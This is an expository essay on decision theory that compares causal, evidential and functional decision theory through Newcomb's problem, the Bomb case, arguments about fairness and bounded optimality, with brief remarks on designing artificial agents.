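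Causal theorists often reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. James Joyce retells Newcomb's problem in a way that makes this reply attractive. On Monday, a wealthy psychologist stops you and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that he predicted your answer last Friday, and that he put a million dollars in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. Refusing the bill won't change whether the million is there. People who refuse tend to be rich, but a causal theorist will say this is only because the psychologist favors people who turn down free money.

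The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this reply is partly true and partly false. If taking one box is irrational, then the predictor does reward people for an irrational choice that she expects them to make. But she doesn't require them to be irrational, because she pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast her with a predictor who enriches only the followers of "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Their wealth would not support the rule, because that predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them for what she expects them to do, and anyone can take one box. Greene thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents do worse in this problem.

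When both boxes are transparent, followers of both EDT and CDT take all the money they see, so the predictor nearly always leaves box B empty for them. Someone who would have left the $1,000 behind can then ask evidentialists, as well as causalists, why they aren't rich. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its motivation is to connect rationality more closely with success, rather than to defend a particular definition of expected utility.

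### Dispositions, resolutions and strategies

David Gauthier proposed an early version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that the acts it leads to are then rational too. Greene restates this as the rule that an agent should now carry out her part of a plan if that plan had the highest expected utility at some earlier time.

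The rule doesn't specify which earlier time matters, and in Newcomb's problem everything turns on that. The best plan is to take one box until the predictor makes her forecast, and to take both boxes from then on. (Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, on which an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. This covers promises that pay off. It does not cover threats, because carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves a person worse off than never having made it.)

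In 1990, Edward McClennen proposed the resolute chooser, who acts on the resolutions she has actually made. If she hears about the predictor in advance, she resolves to take one box and later does so. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the prediction only when she is standing in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

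Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) therefore relies on commitments that the agent would have made, whether or not she had the chance. She considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. She evaluates them using her initial credences, the ones she would have before receiving any evidence at all:

*U*(*S*) = Σ *P*₀(*W*, supposing strategy *S*) × *V*(*W*)

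Here *W* is a possible world, *V*(*W*) is its value and *P*₀ stands for the initial credences. Meacham left open whether to read "supposing" evidentially or causally, and Greene finds a problem with each reading. On the evidential reading, the agent gives up smoking in the smoking lesion case. On the causal reading, the best strategy for Newcomb's problem depends on whether she exists before or after the prediction. Suppose the predictor is almost perfect, and let *r* be her initial credence that she exists before the prediction. A one-boxing strategy gains about $999,000 if she does and loses $1,000 if she doesn't, so she should adopt it only if *r* is more than about 0.1%. But nobody knows what credence an agent with no evidence should have about today's date.

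### Greene's experiments

Greene thinks these theories share a sound motive, and he tries to develop a method for it based on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Heads–heads and tails–tails are equally good for both players, so a game theorist reasoning from first principles has them pick at random, and they win half the time. But most people say heads. If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time, and two people who both follow the rule "say heads" always win. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification. Greene likewise wants decision theorists to find out which theories work before looking for the principles behind them.

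He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist. A pharmacist can measure what a drug does without first deciding what counts as health, and a decision theorist can likewise take the agent's goals as given. The decision theorist's experiments are thought experiments, and she deduces their results from the description of the problem.

She begins by describing what the agent believes. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. We can't infer from this how much money anyone wins, because the confidence may be misplaced.

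So the theorist imagines a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. If the agent is 99% confident that the forecast matches her choice, then 99 out of 100 forecasts in that situation are correct. This step stops the agent's errors from counting against the theory, just as nobody blames a flu treatment for failing to help patients who wrongly think they have flu. Greene also assumes that the agent can calculate without limit, and excludes problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they use rather than for what they do or would do.

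The theorist then chooses an independent variable, the thing an experimenter changes while holding other things fixed. Finally, she compares the average results.

Suppose the experimenter varies the act. The predictor has already filled the boxes for a hundred people, and she changes only which boxes each person takes. Each person gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether or not they can see inside. Now suppose she varies the theory instead. Before the predictor examines anyone, she gives a hundred people a theory that recommends taking one box and another hundred a theory that recommends taking both. The average winnings then match EDT's figures for the two choices, $990,000 in the one-box group and $11,000 in the two-box group.

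An evidentialist can also run an experiment, in which she varies the act and lets the forecast vary with it, since the act is evidence about the forecast. When the boxes are transparent, the agent already knows the forecast, so it stays fixed when the act varies.

| What the experimenter varies | Classic problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the forecast fixed | Two boxes, by $1,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
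| The act, with everything it is evidence about free to vary | One box, by $979,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| The theory | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by $979,010 |

Greene concludes that the disagreement is not really about how to define expected utility. Someone can care only about causes and still take one box, as long as she asks what a theory causes rather than what an act causes.

His method also explains why people should smoke in the smoking lesion case. An independent process gives some of the population the lesion, and neither a person's choice nor her theory affects that process. Her choice and theory can change only whether she enjoys smoking.

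The two causal experiments seem to disagree again in a variant of the Death in Damascus puzzle. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow, and Death goes to whichever city his book, written in advance, lists for the man. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. CDT gives him no stable advice, because the more confident he is of staying, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Arif Ahmed added the option of paying $1 to decide by a coin toss that Death cannot foresee. Half the people who pay survive, while nearly everyone else dies. An experiment on theories therefore favors a theory that recommends paying. An experiment on acts appears to favor keeping the dollar, since going to Aleppo after a coin toss has the same effects as going there without one. Greene allows that a causal theorist might avoid this result by describing the man's options differently.

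Each experiment has a definite result, but we can't learn from any of them which variable to test. Greene tests theories because false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all hold people back, and it would be odd if their rationality did so too. Once these other differences are removed, the people who do best should count as the most rational. Many will find this plausible, but causal theorists already believe that rationality can hold people back, as it would have held back the man in Schelling's robbery if he had not taken the drug. For them, Greene's reason assumes the point at issue.

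They can also question how Greene counts success. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that CDT's followers get $1,000 more from any given pair of transparent boxes, and do worse on average only because box B is more often empty for them. He agrees that the lower average would matter to an engineer who wanted an agent to get as much as possible over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is to compare results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and selfish followers of CDT generally do best on that test.

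Greene suspects that no theory does best in every experiment. He holds that the rational act in any experiment is the one recommended by whichever theory does best there. His view therefore supports a single ideal decision theory less than it first appears to, since the theory that does best by his fixed standard may change from problem to problem.

### Functional decision theory as a candidate

More ambitiously, Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a single rule whose followers take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the lesion case.

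An FDT agent has a model of the world that includes its own decision function and anything that copies or predicts that function. For each act available to it, the agent constructs a hypothetical version of the model in which the function returns that act. It then changes everything that depends on the function's output, such as its own behavior, the behavior of its copies and the forecasts of anyone who has modeled it accurately. It leaves everything else alone. Finally, it works out the expected utility of each hypothetical and performs the act that belongs to the best one. Written like the formulas for EDT and CDT, the rule is:

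FDT: *U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(if the agent's decision function returned *A*, *O* would result) × *V*(*O*)

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and the systems that compute it subjunctive dependence. The two distant calculators have this relation because they add the same numbers. Causation is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator shows, her note also depends on the result. Mere correlation is not enough. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a prediction involves subjunctive dependence, as the matching sums do, whereas a lesion only correlates with smoking, as the calculators' colors do with each other.

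They support this distinction by noting that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself, before the predictor makes a forecast, to take one box. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't improve her chances of survival. So even by CDT's own standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to someone choosing how to behave in them.

The mechanism is clearest when an agent plays against an exact psychological twin in another room. Each can cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent treats both choices as the result of the same reasoning, which must reach the same conclusion in both rooms. It cooperates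 because it would then get $1,000,000, whereas defecting would get it only $1,000. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation would be evidence that the twin cooperates.

FDT differs from both older theories in Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he would pay. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is safely in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. Followers of those theories who foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them behind. In expected utility:

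Would pay: (0.99 × −$1,000) + (0.01 × −$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Would not pay: (0.99 × −$1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = −$990,000

The difference is $979,010, the same as with the transparent boxes. Yet many people who think the hitchhiker should pay also think they should take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a story is told deserve little trust. They suggest that people may favor paying partly because they dislike the thought of betraying a rescuer. If so, the story supports FDT less than it seems to, because that moral reason has nothing to do with the driver's ability to predict.

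FDT also goes further than Greene's experiments. Greene's causal experiment begins when an agent can first adopt a theory, so a forecast made before the agent was born cannot count as an effect of the theory. FDT has no such restriction, and Schwarz's Procreation case shows where this leads. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, and the man would not exist, which he considers worse than living in misery. So FDT recommends that he have children, although nothing he does can change the fact that he exists. Schwarz observes that in this problem FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents. A defender can answer that a family of FDT agents who chose otherwise would probably have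 died out, but this helps only if the comparison includes the people who would never have been born.

### Supposing that a function returned something else

To evaluate taking both boxes, an FDT agent that in fact takes one has to suppose that its function returned "two boxes" for the same input, which is logically impossible. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a claim about what would follow from something impossible.

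One of the difficulties Schwarz raises concerns reasoning from false suppositions. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, but would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

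Restricting what follows from the supposition creates other problems. An agent who makes the supposition should presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her credences then violate the laws of probability, which require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems would have stayed the same if it had given a different answer to this one. If they would have changed, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of some other act elsewhere.

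In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which a sum has a different answer, he gets a world without atoms or electrons, which has no value whichever box the agent takes. He calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone gives an account of these suppositions.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason well about mathematical claims that may be impossible. For example, nobody has proved or disproved the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but mathematicians still discuss what would follow if it were false. The comparison fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out what its function returns, but it doesn't explain how the agent should reason if it already knows the answer and has to suppose the opposite.

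One way out is for the agent to suppose something that is possible, even if it is false. Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent who takes one box. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek proposes a similar repair in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he accepts CDT. He points out that "my decision algorithm" can be read in two ways, much like "the president" in "If the president were a woman", which can refer to the man who now holds the office or to whoever would hold it. Yudkowsky and Soares take "my decision algorithm" to refer to one particular function, which could not have returned anything else. If the phrase instead refers to whichever algorithm the agent would have had, the supposition is an ordinary one, since the agent could have had a different algorithm.

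Kocurek argues that this reading still recommends taking one box, smoking, and staying in Damascus. It also suits human beings, who don't know which algorithm they use. But it may not cover every case that FDT's supporters care about. If the agent had used a different algorithm, a predictor who had examined the agent would have found that different algorithm, but a stranger in a distant galaxy who happens to use the same algorithm as the agent would not have changed. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this difficulty when they discuss a variant of FDT in which the agent imagines using another function. They say that to keep the connection with a predictor, the agent must also imagine everyone who predicts its actual function behaving as if that function had changed, and this brings back the impossible supposition.

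Kocurek accepts that an agent that is certain which algorithm it uses must also still make the impossible supposition. A person might become certain after years of therapy or brain scans, and an artificial agent might do so by reading its own source code. He proposes that such an agent can treat the supposition as a change in what its words mean. It looks for an interpretation under which "my function returned two boxes" would be true, and asks what else would be true under that interpretation. The agent's logical words can change meaning while the theorist describing its credences keeps the ordinary meanings, so those credences can still obey the laws of probability as the theorist states them. The proposal lacks a rule for deciding which interpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that this depends on the context and that the problem in a sense remains.

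### Whether two systems run the same function

Even if the supposition makes sense, FDT needs a way to tell which things in the world depend on the agent's function. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same abroad as it does here, the two calculators compute different functions. If foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, they compute the same function in different notation. The machinery is the same either way, so which function the foreign calculator computes seems to depend on how people read the display. If so, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm may also depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

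A loose definition of sameness causes the opposite problem. Under some mapping from physical states to computational ones, part of the US economy might count as running the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent deciding how many boxes to take would then have to imagine the economy changing too.

MacAskill also thinks that most ways of predicting people have nothing to do with their algorithms. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. She can still do better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem. But she has no model of anyone's reasoning, so FDT appears to recommend two boxes. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill answers that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor gets her results. He adds that one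 could turn a simple physical cause into a sophisticated predictor in tiny steps, and that at some step FDT's advice would suddenly change from two boxes to one.

A pragmatic version of FDT sets aside the general question of sameness. The agent begins with the act that CDT recommends and calculates what it can expect from it. It then searches for systems whose outputs match its own, allowing for changes of label. The two calculators match in this sense whatever foreigners mean by a minus sign, because adding or removing the sign turns one set of answers into the other. The agent considers how much it could gain if a match were real and its choice fixed the other system's output, weighs this by the probability of the match, and departs from CDT only if the result is better. Suppose that it would otherwise think box B equally likely to be full or empty, so that CDT values taking both boxes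 at $501,000. If *m* is its credence that the prediction matches its choice in this way, then taking one box is worth

(*m* × $1,000,000) + ((1 − *m*) × $500,000)

which is more than $501,000 when *m* exceeds 0.2%.

On this version, we should expect sudden changes of advice. An agent facing a predictor who looks only at nationality has no match to use, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent takes one box. If the agent becomes clever enough to know whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both boxes outside. The US economy does not affect the advice, because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could use.

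This makes FDT easier to apply but somewhat weakens its claim to be the ideal theory. Agents who differ in their skill at finding matches can face the same problem and choose differently, and on the pragmatic version each of them may be choosing correctly. This would be strange if FDT were a single standard of right choice, though it is normal for a decision procedure. A causal theorist will also object to the earlier step of treating one's own choice as fixing what the other system does, even if tests on many inputs show that the two systems agree.

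### The Bomb case

MacAskill raises a further objection that would remain even if someone solved all these problems. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation to find out which box the agent would take, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. The predictor makes one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect.

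CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's function returned "Left" in this situation, the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Before the prediction, the two policies have these expected costs:

Take Right: $100

Take Left: *D* × 10⁻²⁴

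Taking Left is the cheaper policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb, and if she follows that policy, she will die in agony to save $100.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in, and certain what each option will bring her, should choose the option with the highest utility. She has no uncertainty to average over, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility. Some philosophers hold that nobody should ever be completely certain of such facts, but MacAskill says that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose. Ben Garfinkel proposes a similar principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. He thinks that violating this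 principle counts more against a theory than being self-effacing does, though he admits he has little besides intuition to support this ranking.

Defenders of FDT reply that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out choices that look sensible. It forbids the hitchhiker to pay once he has reached the city. It also keeps its followers from profiting from a favorable bet. Suppose an accurate predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but he pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would pay after a loss. People who would pay after a loss gain 50 cents per bet on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse, so the predictor never pays her when she wins. MacAskill's supporters can accept both results, as causal theorists already do, and say that being unable to bind oneself is a misfortune.

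Another reply is that the agent reading the note may be a simulation. To predict what the agent will do on reading the note, the predictor may have to show it to a simulated agent. If the agent would take Left, the simulated agent reads the note every time, while the real one reads it only once in 10²⁴ times. So an agent who reads it should be almost certain that she is the simulation and that taking Left will save a real person $100. This reply works only if she cares more about the real person than about what happens to herself in the next minute. MacAskill could also stipulate that she knows she is real.

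Demski's reply doesn't depend on such details. In the story, he notes, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who follows FDT will do better than someone who follows CDT or EDT. Complaining about the bomb is like making a bet at those odds, losing, and calling the bet irrational because it lost. CDT and EDT consider only the agent's present information, on which Left is terrible and Right is slightly costly. FDT also considers the prior probabilities, meaning the chances of each situation before the agent found herself in one, so a situation that almost never occurs has almost no weight in the choice of a policy. Demski therefore thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to face it, and that theories should be graded on how their followers do under that specification.

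A correspondent quoted in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) similarly guesses that game theorists would get the right answers once someone had fully specified these problems, and that FDT may be a way of specifying them rather than a new account of how to choose. The piece comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper.

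By this point the two sides agree that taking Left is the better policy before the prediction but the worse act once the bomb is there. MacAskill evaluates the act, using the credences the agent has when she chooses, while Demski evaluates the policy, using the credences that she or her designer would have had beforehand. Each is right, by his own way of counting, that his side gets more utility. Schwarz, discussing a blackmailer who could ruin someone but will go away for $1, calls it insane not to pay. But he concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove the other side wrong from neutral premises.

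According to MacAskill, the impasse arises because Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear what FDT is meant to evaluate. He compares the options to those in ethics, where a rule-consequentialist judges sets of rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. She can therefore call an act right even if another would have done more good. A proponent of FDT could likewise judge decision functions by their results and acts by the functions they come from.

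The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that theories like FDT are about commitment and that the two camps have been talking past each other. An academic causal theorist can agree that an agent would do better by committing to take Left before the predictor runs the simulation. But the agent in MacAskill's story never made that commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should still act as she would ideally have committed to act, and causal theorists see no reason why she should.

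## The view that a theory is best only for a given environment, goal and machine

No decision theory is best in every situation, because for any theory *T* there is a problem in which all its rivals do better. Suppose an examiner finds out which theory each agent uses, pays nothing to agents that use *T*, and pays $1 to everyone else. An agent that uses *T* can't earn the dollar, whatever it chooses.

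One of Ngo's readers argued against the idea of an ideal decision theory on the grounds that someone could punish an AI for using it, whichever theory it was. Many classes of decision problems have optimal solutions, but no such class covers all of reality. The reader still thought that some theories are better than others, and that the space of possible theories has "sweet spots". For example, future AI systems will probably work in environments where programs are routinely copied and simulated, and simple theories that handle copies and simulations already exist.

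If no theory does best on every problem, the ranking of theories depends on how common each kind of problem is. Suppose there are two theories, A and B. With probability *w*, an agent meets an examiner who pays a dollar to any agent except those that use A. Otherwise, it meets one who pays a dollar to any agent except those that use B. An agent that uses A then earns 1 − *w* dollars on average, and one that uses B earns *w*. A is the better theory to have if *w* is below one-half, regardless of how well agents reason with either theory.

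Schwarz uses a case like this against the claim that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT. If someone gave FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents great ones, a sensible engineer would not build an FDT agent. A reader called artifax replied in 2019 that no decision theory can protect its users from being punished for using it, so the case can hardly count against FDT in particular. The reply is correct and answers the charge that FDT is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't support the claim that FDT, or any other theory, is best in every environment.

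The argument may seem too easy to matter. We could also show that jogging is not always good for people by imagining a tyrant who shoots joggers, but nobody would give up jogging because of that. So people who hope for a single best theory have tried to set such cases aside.

### Fair problems

In a draft of their paper, quoted by Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" dilemma, and often better. They called a dilemma fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would have behaved, in that dilemma. The examiner's game is unfair by this definition because two agents that would behave identically receive different sums. A game in which a predictor fills a box according to what the agent would do in some other game is also unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair.

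Schwarz objects that the test relies on the phrase "depends only on", which the rival theories interpret differently. Evidentialists will say that an outcome depends on an act if the act is evidence for it. By that measure, EDT often does better than FDT. In the smoking lesion case, for instance, people who abstain tend to live longer than people who smoke. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is already in box B, which is outside her control.

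The causal theorist can't call a comparison unfair merely because it depends on something outside the agent's control. Traffic is outside a traveller's control too, and nobody thinks her choice between walking and taking the bus is unfair. The difference is that followers of every theory run into heavy traffic equally often, whereas followers of CDT find box B empty far more often than followers of FDT. A causal theorist can therefore say that a fair comparison gives both groups the same boxes, but supporters of FDT reject that way of counting success.

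| What the outcome may depend on in a fair problem | Is Newcomb's problem fair? | Theory that this reading favors |
|---|---|---|
| What the act causes, with the boxes as they stand | No | CDT |
| What the act is evidence for | Yes | EDT |
| What the agent's decision function returns | Yes | FDT |

Schwarz accepts that on some readings FDT agents get more utility in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems. But he considers such a reading peculiar and tailored to FDT, and he knows of no independent test of fairness by which FDT always does better.

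MacAskill makes a similar complaint in a passage that Garfinkel quotes in *Realism and Rationality* (2019). He thinks that saying FDT does best in a class of problems is a weak argument if nobody can define the class or explain why it is interesting. Even with a definition, he says, claiming that FDT does better in the classic cases would beg the question, because the dispute is about how to understand expected utility.

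One could avoid the word "depends" and call a problem fair if it treats any two agents the same whenever they would behave the same way in it. This excludes the examiner's game without assuming a view about causes. Newcomb's problem still counts as fair, but the definition does not determine whether to compare agents who face the same boxes or agents whom the predictor has examined separately. So a neutral definition of fairness can rule out arbitrary punishments, but it cannot also determine which of CDT, EDT and FDT is best.

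Some real problems are also unfair by any of these definitions. An employer may reject applicants because of how they reason, regardless of what they would do in the job, and a government may ban one kind of program and license another that behaves identically. An engineer whose product will be sold there has to account for the ban. A theory that did best on all fair problems would still be best only for a certain class of environments, though that class might be large and interesting.

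### Other agents as part of the environment

Garfinkel points out that even a fully described problem may not have one best algorithm, because which algorithm is best depends on the alternatives we imagine. Suppose that both players in the game between two psychological twins defect and leave with $1,000 each. If only one twin had been born with an algorithm that cooperates, that twin would have left with nothing, so the defecting algorithm does better by $1,000. If both had been born with the cooperative algorithm, each would have left with $1,000,000, so the defecting algorithm does worse by $999,000. Garfinkel doubts that researchers can do much more than list several sets of alternatives and note which algorithm does best in each.

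Artifax proposed narrowing the list by ignoring situations that could never arise. If a perfect predictor fills the transparent boxes, no CDT agent ever sees two full ones, so it is pointless to ask how much CDT would earn there. Schwarz answered that the predictors in his examples are very good but not perfect, so a CDT agent will occasionally see two full boxes. How much these rare occasions should count is again a question about which environments to include and how heavily to weight them.

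When an agent's environment contains other agents trying to outguess it, its best move can change over time. The forum post *Which decision theory should we use?* illustrates this with a scientist who watches an opponent play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors and counts 35 papers, 32 rocks and 33 scissors. Always playing scissors would have won 35 of those rounds and lost 32. But if the opponent notices and switches to rock, scissors loses every time. Choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

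The random strategy is the safest way to play rock-paper-scissors, but on average it wins no more often than it loses, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Someone who wants to beat weak players should therefore play differently from someone who fears strong ones. Many other games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two people each write down a claim on $100, and they receive what they claimed only if the claims add up to $100 or less. The best claim is $30 against someone who will claim $70 and $80 against someone who will claim $20, and any pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium.

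One commenter on the post thought that no theory for a single player would produce equilibrium play in all games if everyone adopted it, because the equilibrium people settle on often depends on circumstances behind the game that the list of moves and payoffs leaves out. This doubt was too strong for two-player games, and the commenter later accepted that John Nash had dealt with bargaining between two people who can threaten each other. For larger groups, where some players can combine against others, game theorists have proposed many solutions but have not agreed on one.

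### Changing what the agent wants

An engineer who wants agents to do well in a certain environment can also change their goals. Schwarz illustrates this with his own version of the twin problem. Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both stay silent, each spends one year in prison. If both confess, each spends five years there. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses, just as it defects in the version with money. Now suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so that she wants to reduce the total:

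| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Silence is now at least as good as confessing in both columns and far better in one, so CDT recommends it. If the clone has the same concern for Twinky, each of them serves one year instead of five. Pride can help in a similar way in cases of blackmail. A CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone.

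Schwarz thinks that situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma come up often and probably did so throughout human evolution, while situations like Newcomb's problem hardly ever come up. If he wanted an agent to do well in such a world, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it would lose little by this because it would almost never face the problem.

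Supporters of FDT can object that they asked how an agent should pursue the goals it has, whereas Schwarz's agent succeeds because he has given it different ones. The objection is good if the goals are fixed, as they are for a selfish prisoner deciding what to do. It matters less to an engineer, who can adjust the goals and the decision theory together and wants the combination that works best. Schwarz concludes that how FDT compares with CDT depends on the environment, the measure of success, and what the agents care about.

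### Bounded optimality

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian turned dependencies of this kind into a definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start with an agent function *f*, a complete rule that gives the agent's action for every sequence of inputs it might receive. *E* is the environment, or a range of environments with a probability for each. *U* measures how good the resulting history is. *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*) is then the utility that an agent behaving as *f* prescribes would get on average. The ideal is easy to define:

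Ideal agent function: the *f* that maximizes *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*)

This definition ignores the work of calculating what *f* prescribes. A real agent is a program *l* running on a machine *M*, and Russell and Subramanian write Agent(*l*, *M*) for the behavior that results, including any delays. Their alternative is:

Bounded-optimal program: the *l* that maximizes *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*), out of all the programs that *M* can run

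Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a route and loses 6 units of utility for each second of delay. An exact planner takes 10 seconds to find a route worth 100 units, while a rule of thumb takes 1 second to find one worth 70.

| | Original machine | Machine five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 100 − (6 × 10) = 40 | 100 − (6 × 2) = 88 |
| Rule of thumb | 70 − (6 × 1) = 64 | 70 − (6 × 0.2) = 68.8 |

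The rule of thumb is better than the planner on the original machine but worse on the fast one, and the two are equally good on a machine 1.8 times as fast as the original. Changing the environment can also reverse the order, since the planner is better on the original machine if each second takes less than about 3.3 off the score. Changing the goal can have the same effect. If the customer values the perfect route at 130 instead of 100, the planner scores 70, which is more than the rule of thumb scores.

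An agent could work out for itself which method to use, but that takes time, as does deciding how much time to spend on it, and this regress could continue forever. Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by evaluating whole programs from the outside, so a program's score already includes any time it spends checking its own methods. If a robot takes half a second to decide between the planner and the rule, and then correctly chooses the rule, it scores 70 − (6 × 1.5), or 61, which is less than it would have scored by using the rule immediately.

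In a more varied environment, the check can improve the average score. Suppose each second of delay lowers the score by 6 in half the robot's jobs and by only 1 in the other half. The planner then averages 65 and the rule of thumb 66.5. A program that spends half a second identifying the kind of job, then uses the better method for it, scores 61 on urgent jobs and 89.5 on the others, for an average of 75.25. So a program should spend time choosing a method in some environments and not in others, and there is no need for a general principle about how much reflection is rational.

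Russell and Subramanian propose a standard that depends less on the particular machine. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well as the best program for the original machine when it is given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. They also show how to build programs that have this property whatever the time limits are. Such a program runs a one-second method, then a two-second method, then a four-second method and so on, and keeps the latest answer. Suppose the deadline comes after *t* seconds, and that longer methods give better answers. The first method that needs at least *t* seconds needs less than 2*t*, and all the methods up to and including it need less than 4*t* in total. So on a machine four times as fast, the program has an answer by the deadline as good as the one it would have had on the original machine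 if its designer had known the deadline in advance.

Such results suggest that some designs are good across many machines and deadlines, much as Ngo's reader expected. They don't remove the dependence on *E* and *U*, so one might say that the view's ideal theory is "run the program that maximizes *V*". This is true in the sense that the instruction is the same for everyone, just as "eat what your body needs" is the same for a sprinter and a diabetic, but nobody can act on it until *E*, *U* and *M* are specified.

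The instruction also takes *V* as given, but working out *V* requires saying what would happen if the agent ran program *l*, which is part of the old dispute. When predictors examine programs before filling the boxes, one-boxing programs earn more, and causal theorists can accept this. Garfinkel thinks that if an AI will face Newcomb problems and cannot modify itself, causal theorists would not recommend giving it an algorithm that always acts as CDT advises.

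The same problem arises when designers resemble each other as the twins do. Two engineers with the same training might each build one of the players in the twin game, without any contact. An engineer who holds the other's program fixed should install a program that defects, while one who treats her choice as evidence of what the other installs should install a program that cooperates. Bounded optimality moves the question from the agent to its designer. This helps when only the agent is predictable, but a predictable designer still needs a view about causes and evidence before she can calculate *V*.

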